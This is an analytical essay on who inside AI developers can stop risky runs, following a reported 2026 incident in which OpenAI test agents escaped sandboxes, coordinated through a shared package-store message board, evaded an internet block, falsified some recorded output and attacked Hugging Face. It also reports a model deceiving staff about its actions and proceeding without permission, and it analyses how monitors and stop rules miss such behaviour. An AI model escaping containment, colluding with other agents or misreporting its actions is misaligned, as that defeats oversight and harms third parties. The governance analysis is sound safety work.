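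BusinessToday reports that in OpenAI's replay of the July events, the same monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox. But agents had first reached the internet from the rebuilt server three days before the breach, and the alert came only about 30 hours before the breach, so the 30 minutes seem to start from a later escape. The monitors may be better at detecting an agent that breaks out of its sandbox than the less obvious rule-breaking that comes first. If so, people will still have to judge signs like those of 27 June.

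### Why most justified stops may be false alarms

Real incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless behaviour. As another illustration with invented figures, suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 alerts, of which two are real. It flags 90% of the real ones and 2% of the rest, and staff stop the run each time:

- real alerts flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- harmless alerts flagged: 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20
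- total stops: about 22, of which 1.8 / 21.8, or about 8%, are warranted

Researchers whose work is stopped 22 times, about 20 of them for false alarms, will probably conclude that the system is broken. But with the costs used earlier, each stop is still worth making, because the 8% chance that it is for a real incident is well above the 1% threshold. The 22 stops cost about $44 million and prevent an expected $360 million of damage. A responder who feels only a tenth of the cost of an incident would have a threshold of 10% and would not make any of them.

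The result depends heavily on how rare real incidents are. If only two alerts in 10,000 are real, the same monitor causes about 202 stops, of which 0.9% are warranted. That is just below the threshold, so the stops do slightly more harm than they prevent. A developer that extends its monitoring to more ordinary work, as OpenAI has, may well reduce the share of alerts that are real, since it adds many harmless alerts and few real ones.

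Alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop taking frequent alarms seriously, makes matters worse. If tired responders in the first illustration dismissed half of the flags at random, they would save $22 million in pauses but lose $180 million of protection. They would also usually feel vindicated, because about 92% of the alerts they dismissed would turn out to be harmless.

Better evidence reduces the number of needless stops. Cutting the share of harmless alerts that the monitor flags from 2% to 0.5% would avoid about 15 stops in the first illustration and save $30 million. This is the main argument for OpenAI's staged design, in which detectors that need little computing examine everything and investigators that need more examine only what the detectors pass on. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. Whether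 that is good value depends on how many false alarms remain, and OpenAI has not published how often it pages staff or how often the alarm is real.

A company can also cut an agent off from the network, freeze one session or ask a person to look. These steps are less disruptive than stopping the run, so they require less evidence. In July OpenAI described a monitor for long-running internal work that pauses a session and lets the user examine it before continuing. It also warned customers that its monitors for Astra would occasionally interrupt legitimate tasks. When that happens, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

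Letting the user decide works tolerably for an employee's own coding session, but it would be a poor rule for a training run, because the researcher reviewing the problem would also want the run to finish. For training, OpenAI plans different thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run and correcting it before the next one. Staff may choose the milder response because it causes less trouble. After OpenAI's milder response on 5 July, agents were on the internet again within three days.

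### Who ordered OpenAI's pauses?

As far as the public record shows, no on-call responder used the new powers to order OpenAI's longest pauses of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted form of code execution, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

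OpenAI also paused some of Astra's development, although Astra had no part in the July attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This again shifted the burden of proof, because nobody had to show that the work was dangerous for it to stay paused until its environment met the standard. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

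OpenAI's posts about these pauses use "we" and do not name the person who decided. Altman probably approved the larger pauses or delegated the decision, given his role under the Preparedness Framework. It is not public whether the CISO proposed any of them, or whether anyone wanted to resume sooner.

According to California, human reviewers stopped the affected run after the escape on 20 September. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The reviewers' decision is the best public example of staff using something like the new stop authority, though they apparently took longer than intended under the rules. The 11-day halt was far more expensive, and again OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision.

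More is public about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI cancelled at the end of September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain explained the reasons for the cancellation, but the account does not show that she made the decision.

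Cancelling a release is an approval decision at a gate, so it shows little about who can interrupt a run. The decision was also easier because OpenAI lost relatively little: it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to use the same base model for further training. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Cancelling would be harder if customers loved a model that the safety team distrusted.

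During a long pause, a developer also loses ground to rivals that keep working. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards across the industry. If competitors had to stop in the same circumstances, each would lose less by pausing, and all of them would be less likely to have an incident that warranted stopping.

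### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before starting or resuming any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), but OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training. It calls them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

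*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail. The documentation must cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone other than the author then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result. Each can veto the run.

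If each reviewer has a veto, a run can go ahead only when all of them consider the risk acceptable, so the most cautious reviewer can stop it. That would be much stronger than the SAG's position, since OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG. But two of the three posts are in research, and the people who hold them presumably also want the run to happen. The Chinese word used for the third post can mean either safety or security. It probably refers to the head of safety, in which case the CISO would still have no veto. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto.

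Under the guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. That should give the leader a stronger personal reason to avoid missing an incident, but it could also tempt them to describe one as minor. The board's Safety and Security Committee would therefore be able to see the documentation, and auditors would have enough access to check it.

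Two provisions would make some pauses automatic or nearly so. If a new flaw undermined the argument for safety, OpenAI would have to activate a plan for pausing all training that relied on that argument. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the system would pause the run automatically. This would remove the responder's fear of blame only when no one answers. A responder who acknowledges the alert and then hesitates, as may have happened on 20 September, would still have to decide whether to pause the run.

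A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. In June, OpenAI could have written one like that for its sandboxes, which it had tested and believed to be isolated. The dissent report is the best protection against such mistakes, if its author knows enough to ask what a package store might let agents do and has time to find out. Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that implementing it fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where it was.

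The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule limited to training might not have covered that run. The rule would have covered the training in May, when agents were already using the message board and getting past the internet block. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now trained its frontier models with no live internet access, which makes some of the hardest decisions about stopping a run less likely.

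## Should security and risk staff stand apart from research or work inside it?

An AI developer can keep its security and risk staff in a separate department or place them in the research teams whose work they check. Staff in a separate department can contradict researchers more freely, but staff inside research usually learn of problems sooner. OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to research in the summer of 2026. In July it put safety and research under one vice-president. By August it had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Unnamed sources later told Reuters that a product executive had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems.

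### Seeing a problem and pressing it

A separate department has its own head, budget and reporting line. Its staff do not depend on researchers for pay or promotion, so they can call a test unsafe without annoying their own manager. But they know only what their tools detect and what researchers tell them, and they may not hear about a project until it is nearly finished. By then changes are harder to make, so an objection is less welcome and easier to overrule.

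Security and risk staff who work inside research teams sit in planning meetings, see results as they come in and know which odd-looking behaviour is normal. A security engineer in the team that set up ExploitGym might have asked, before the first run, why agents in separate sandboxes shared a package store. But that engineer's manager would have needed results on time and would also have decided the engineer's bonus. The engineer might also have come to accept the team's risks without being pressured, much as the people who worked on Challenger's seals did.

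Some OpenAI staff have worked in both security and research. Fouad Matin ran a security start-up for six years, joined OpenAI's security team and then moved to its Agent Robustness and Control group, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. The group is part of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A move like Matin's brings security knowledge to the people who build agents, but it also takes an experienced person out of the department that might have to object to their work.

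A warning has to pass two hurdles under either design. Somebody must notice the problem in time, and must then press the point with a person who can act:

share of problems that reach a decision = share noticed in time × share pressed

The figures below are invented.

| Where staff work | Noticed in time | Pressed | Reach a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate department | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Inside research, under a research manager | 80% | 50% | 40% |
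| Inside research, but employed by the CISO | 70% | 80% | 56% |

In this example, the separate department would gain much more from better information than from more independence, because it already presses nearly everything it notices. If monitoring raised the share of problems it noticed to 70%, then 63% of problems would reach a decision, more than in any row of the table.

Automated monitoring can make a separate department more attractive because security staff depend less on researchers to tell them about strange behaviour. OpenAI's monitors, for example, now notify security staff directly. Automated code review could have a similar effect. In *The Defender's Window*, an August post on his personal blog, Brockman writes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex checks code changes and helps developers fix flaws before deployment. Such checks might have caught flaws in the sandbox changes that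 employees reportedly made without review. They would probably have missed the agents' message board, which came from how agents used a service, not from a change to its code.

The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in called for different strengths. On 27 June, the on-call staff needed someone who understood the test well enough to tell them which of the agents' actions were part of it. At AISI in July, the people running the evaluation did this within minutes of a security alert. For the restart on 7 July, someone independent of the research schedule would have been more useful than someone close to the research. A developer could reasonably place people close to the research to spot and interpret warnings, but have someone outside it approve restarts and releases.

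### Embedded staff who answer to the CISO

One compromise is to place security staff in research teams but let the CISO hire them, assess them and set their pay. Researchers direct much of the security staff's daily work, but in a disagreement, security staff can go to the CISO without asking the research manager. Microsoft has a more senior version of this arrangement, with deputy CISOs for its engineering groups.

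Embedding security staff in research teams while having them report elsewhere requires many people, because a security engineer who covers ten teams will not be close to any of them. The separate reporting line also only partly protects staff from the influence of the colleagues they work with every day. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks. Many of its examiners worked at the banks but reported to the Fed, and Beim still found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. A developer could move embedded staff to a new team every year or two, though each move would waste some of the knowledge that made them useful.

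The compromise also assumes that the CISO can win an argument with the head of research. If the CISO has little influence with top management, embedded staff will bring problems to someone who cannot solve them.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls lines. The people who run the work manage its risks. Specialists in risk, compliance or security advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the other two groups and report to the board.

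Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, adapted this model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Researchers and product developers would be responsible for the risks of what they build, a risk team would oversee them, and internal auditors would assess whether the arrangement worked. Schuett argued that this could reveal risks nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee managers.

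OpenAI's message board is a good example of a risk that, as far as the public record shows, nobody had the job of interpreting.

A security team spans more than one of the three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors lists information security among the specialisms that oversee others, but security staff also run and repair systems. OpenAI's responders, for example, rebuilt Artifactory on the night of 5 July. People who have spent the night repairing a server are not the best judges of whether tests can safely resume on it, so a developer might ask other security staff to make that judgement.

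Developers can also automate some of the work of challenging research teams. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from its research systems, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. A research manager would find it harder to dismiss a model's actual escape from a sandbox than a colleague's worry that one could happen.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for auditors who report directly to the board and are independent of senior management. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) These auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds cost and friction and depends on auditors who are willing to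 find fault, and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits.

Auditors work too slowly to stop a run that has gone wrong, but they can ask routine questions months earlier. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked when someone had last reviewed the security of the sandboxes. Reuters' sources suggest that no one had done so recently.

The model also has a poor record in banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted a "misplaced sense of security" at many banks. The commission found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people who ran the business. AI developers could easily repeat this, since a well-known researcher may have far more standing than anyone who checks the research.

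The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 Three Lines Model lets a company combine the people who do the work with those who oversee its risk. It requires independence from management only for internal audit. OpenAI could therefore merge safety with research and still follow the model, if auditors outside both teams checked the result. Its planned share offering might help, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq does not, however, and auditors at listed companies spend much of their time on financial controls.

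### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI began reorganising its safety staff before it knew about the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

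Agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems the next day. Therefore, the merger was not a response to the attack, and it came too late to explain the missed warnings in May and June.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

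An update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the division of the work. The two accounts differ mostly on whether several leaders in different fields who share a boss still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

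Brockman defended the restructuring as a way to get "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web adds its own argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers can get problems fixed.

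Critics reply that safety staff who report inside research have less independence and less power to delay a product. They also distrust the timing, because OpenAI was preparing for a share offering that could value it at about $1 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a wider restructuring. The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products.

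The share offering is a plausible motive, but little direct evidence supports it. Nobody appears to have lost a job when OpenAI divided the Preparedness work, so the company can't have saved much money. It may have wanted to show investors a simpler organisation, believed Brockman's argument, or both.

OpenAI's history gives the critics a better argument. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Staff who saw this may doubt that any new safety structure will last. But it also weakens the case for separate teams, because these teams were separate and OpenAI's leaders closed them anyway. Separation gives a team only modest independence if the managers it might contradict can dissolve it.

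### Who has the Preparedness team's powers now?

The Preparedness team never had formal power to stop a release, since OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the chief executive or his designee. The Next Web wrote that a named team used to be responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold. The framework gives the team a smaller role than that, though in practice leaders may usually have accepted its conclusions.

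The people who design the tests have a lot of influence because they determine what senior managers learn about a model. The research leaders for each field, whom OpenAI's statement did not name, presumably have this influence now. A leader who wanted to object would go to Jain and then presumably to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. It is not public whether any of them sits on the SAG. The cybersecurity leader's job differs from that of Dane Stuckey, the CISO, because it concerns what models could do to other people's systems.

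The fields in OpenAI's statement match the three capabilities the framework tracks. This may leave a gap, because the July attack also involved agents that cooperated and evaded limits without permission, which does not fit neatly under any of the three. Jain is in a position to see all the risks together, and OpenAI's newer rules send reports of misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders. Both should help, provided someone recognises the behaviour as worth reporting.

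The new arrangement was soon tested when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in early August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that researchers would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. An executive responsible for both safety and research can impose such a delay herself, whereas a safety chief outside research would have had to persuade the head of research to accept it. It is not known whether Glaese made this decision.

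This is good evidence that integration does not prevent a company from stopping. In *What Also Happened*, Zvi accused OpenAI of "highly negligent" conduct before the attack but found its internal response much better afterwards. But OpenAI made these decisions weeks after its agents had attacked another company, while politicians and reporters were watching. A warning that came without that scrutiny, before a release customers were waiting for, would be a harder test of whether Glaese's research duties affect her judgement on safety.

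### Security work under a product executive

A product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, was reportedly in charge of OpenAI's effort to secure its own systems. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said he reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to the account published by NDTV. OpenAI told Reuters that it has a strong approach to security under Stuckey.

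Employees had complained about security for years, but the engineers arrived only after a public attack, and on the order of a product executive. Critics could reasonably see this as a sign that the CISO lacked power, but no public evidence shows whether Stuckey had asked for the engineers earlier. If he had asked in the spring and been refused, that would be strong evidence that he had little influence, but if he asked in late July and had them within weeks, the system worked fairly well.

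The reading more favourable to OpenAI is that security work needs engineers, and the person who manages engineers is best placed to assign them to it. Unlike Equifax's security team, Sottiaux can presumably make sure that a repair gets done. An executive responsible for both security and products also has less reason to treat security as an obstacle imposed by another team, and engineers who built a system often know best where it is weak.

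Brockman gives other companies similar advice in his post, first recommending that they give security and engineering departments the support and resources to act quickly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times in September that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security (DT Next).

AI as Normal Technology offers another reason to welcome the transfer. It argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it calls for organisational changes so that companies adopt them. If it is right, OpenAI's most urgent problem was putting existing protections in place, which a large group of engineers with a powerful manager can do faster than a small security team with better ideas.

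But Sottiaux can presumably also move the engineers back if a launch falls behind, and, like Brockman, he could settle that conflict without anyone else knowing. Anthropic's similar effort, which its security team directed, overlooked contractors' tests but set strict criteria for when product teams could return to normal work. OpenAI has not disclosed comparable conditions for its engineers' return. A rule that the engineers could leave the project only with Stuckey's agreement would give the CISO a decision right over resources while leaving Sottiaux in charge of the project.

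## What do laws and outside reviewers add?

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish their own rules and report serious harm. They seldom change who inside a company can act on a warning. The provisions on governance and incident reports in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice do not require a security officer with stop authority. The EU code comes closest to shifting power, because it describes a senior risk monitor who has no responsibility for research or products. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to assess how much power a developer's responsible staff have.

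### What the state laws require inside a company

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One of these, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The phrase doesn't specify any post, reporting line or decision-making authority, so a developer could satisfy it by writing that the chief executive makes all the decisions.

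The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats the phrase but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. That may give New York slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague answer.

An earlier version of New York's law went further and would have made developers designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that requirement with the published framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticising the whole bill, so this doesn't explain why the personnel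 requirement was dropped. A compliance officer might not have been able to stop a run even if the requirement had stayed. Developers must now give the state three contacts to answer its inquiries, and a lawyer could do that job.

New York might still require AI developers to have a chief information security officer (CISO), if the RAISE Act gives the office that will administer it broad enough powers to make rules. That office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to have a CISO.

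The state laws can also protect a decision right, but only after a developer has granted it and published it. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule into its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million for breaking the rule. OpenAI would also have to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it could not quietly drop the rule after a few disruptive false alarms.

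California also has no systematic way to check what developers do in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law "foundational but limited" and questioned whether rules centred on disclosure are enough to address catastrophic risk.

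### Illinois and the "empowerment" of senior staff

Illinois tried to fill this gap in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

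The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". An auditor could check the designation by reading an organisation chart, but to assess empowerment they would need to find out what happened when the designated person disagreed with someone.

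In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether the responsible staff have enough authority and resources. It suggests that developers prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, documenting how staff escalate critical incidents, and having the board or a committee oversee catastrophic risk. A company could adopt all of these sensible suggestions and still have nobody on duty at night with the authority to stop a run.

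The law also doesn't make clear whose empowerment the auditor must assess. "Such implementation" most likely means carrying out the framework and the law's other requirements for it, so an auditor could focus on the executive in charge of compliance and never interview the CISO or an on-call responder. The audit covers only the section on frameworks and related disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents, so a thorough auditor would have a reason to ask about stop authority.

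The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor can recommend improvements but cannot order them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

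Suitable auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. METR, for example, took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack but used free computing credits, and it is unclear from the law's definitions whether those credits would count as a financial interest. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, according to the Daily Herald. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

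### The EU code's separate risk monitor

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific about internal roles than the state laws. It requires companies that sign it to define four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models:

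- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risk. The code suggests a board committee or an independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risk and the response to serious incidents. This goes to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments. The code suggests a chief risk officer or a similar executive.
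- Assurance means telling the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate. An internal audit department could do this.

The third role matters most for independence because the executive who holds it "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. However, this rule is part of an optional model structure. If a company adopts the structure, the code presumes that it has allocated responsibilities properly, but a company may allocate them differently if that suits its organisation.

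Under this model, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, could own the risk but not monitor it. Anthropic would have the same problem if it made Jared Kaplan, who was both chief science officer and responsible scaling officer, the monitor. The code does not prohibit either executive's combination of duties. Each company could appoint someone else as monitor or argue that its own arrangement works equally well.

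The model structure does not give the monitor authority to stop a run either. Risk owners manage the response to serious incidents, so a company that followed the structure closely could leave the decision to interrupt a run with its head of research, who wants the run to finish.

The code does more than the state laws to give people the means to use their authority. It requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge" to everyone with assigned responsibilities. A right to information might have helped OpenAI's leaders learn of the message board in July, but only if they had known what to ask for.

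The code also limits what a company can do before anything has gone wrong. A company that signs it may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must stop until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable. But the code does not specify who makes this judgement, and the company sets the criteria.

An early warning can force a company to repeat the judgement. If a serious incident or near miss involving the same or a similar model seriously undermines the company's argument for safety, the company must update its report on the model and reassess the risk in full. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory might have been such a near miss. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it may not have had a report to update. But because the requirement also covers incidents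 involving similar models, OpenAI could have had to update its report on a released one.

Nobody could have enforced this before the break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was three weeks after the break-in. A recall also would not have stopped a test inside OpenAI's own research network.

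### When a developer must report an incident

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. All three also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

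The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most early warnings. An incident normally has to involve death, injury, or a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53's whistleblower rules require. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

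OpenAI's agents falsified some of their recorded output, so a regulator could argue that the July attack met this last condition. OpenAI could reply that the falsified records did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for evaluations might not help the company. But the responders on 27 June would have had little reason to think that a port sweep required them to notify anyone.

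The deadlines would have mattered if the laws had covered smaller incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report the Artifactory compromise, which it discovered on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the breach of Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, nine days after the breach. A regulator that received the earlier report might have asked why the tests had already resumed, although the reporting provisions would not have allowed it to stop them.

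The EU code sets a lower threshold for reporting than a death or a billion-dollar loss. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or having reasonable grounds to suspect, that their model was involved. This deadline gives them more reason to find out quickly what happened, but it mostly improves what their staff do after the breach.

The table compares the legal texts with the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

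| Measure | Internal roles | Effect before an incident | Report after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Internal governance practices", without named posts | The developer must follow the framework it has published | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same phrase, with a description "in detail"; three contacts for the state | As in California | Within 72 hours |
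| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The same phrase; auditors assess the "empowerment" of senior staff | As in California, plus auditors' recommendations | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Separate oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Depends on how each company carries it out | No legal deadline |

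### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The board committee it calls for would add little at OpenAI, which already has the Safety and Security Committee. An outside auditor could add more, since no state will require one until 2028. But a company that signed the accord could give its auditor little access without breaking the law.

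Federal rules could eventually replace some of the state requirements. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own law if the federal one requires equivalent audits. A voluntary accord probably does not meet that condition. The executive order Trump signed in June may not either, since it set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins notes.

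Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to embed outside evaluators. The clearest public progress by December was OpenAI's 16 November agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic was already collecting test transcripts for METR in August.

An evaluator inside a company could help most by recognising warnings. Someone from METR reading the agents' messages in early July would have had no release date to meet and would probably have found the messages alarming. But the evaluator would need access to the right records. When METR and Redwood investigated the July attack, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. An evaluator under similar terms could study what the agents did but not how well the on-call staff responded.

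Evaluators' main leverage is their ability to tell the public what they find, but this is also limited. OpenAI could redact parts of METR's findings, and Apollo cannot freely publish what employees tell it. An Illinois auditor's report will also have redactions, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

On the ladder of authority, an outside evaluator with access to records is informed and may also advise, but the right to observe a run does not include the right to stop it. Evaluators might reasonably refuse the authority to stop runs, because having it would make them share responsibility for the runs they let continue, and they could no longer judge those runs as outsiders. A right to call the board's safety committee directly would suit them better, and would give the committee a source of information that does not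 depend on management.

### What official inquiries could change

Investigators can ask for information that companies have not volunteered. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state should be able to demand internal documents and question staff under oath. If a court considers the questions relevant, the state could find out who approved the restart on 7 July and why the run on 20 September continued for two hours. Staff who expect such questions have a reason to record who made each decision.

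The other inquiries have different powers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it could give public safety promises some legal force. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but a senator can do little more than expose a company's conduct and propose laws. The Australian parliament's inquiry had OpenAI explain publicly why it was slow to report the Medicare breach, which gives developers a reason to notify victims sooner.

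None of these inquiries is publicly known to have focused mainly on what security staff have the authority to decide. The closest question probably came from Congressman Greg Casar, who asked Anthropic whose job it had been to read the network logs from Irregular's tests. That question was about detection, and a follow-up could be whether that person was allowed to stop the test.

A state can also directly change who holds authority inside a developer. In 2025, the Delaware attorney general's terms for OpenAI's restructuring gave the Safety and Security Committee authority to stop releases. A settlement or court order could similarly give on-call staff authority to stop tests in progress, which would probably help them more than any of the three state laws.

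Damages could also matter more than fines. In the earlier illustration, a pause cost $2 million, and a developer that expected to bear only $20 million of a $200 million loss would stop a run at a 10% chance of an incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million would lower that threshold only to about 9.5%, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would lower it to about 8.7%. If a court made the developer pay for all the damage, the threshold would fall to 1%. The on-call responder would benefit only if managers passed this change on, for example by no longer complaining about false alarms.

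### Paperwork and written warnings

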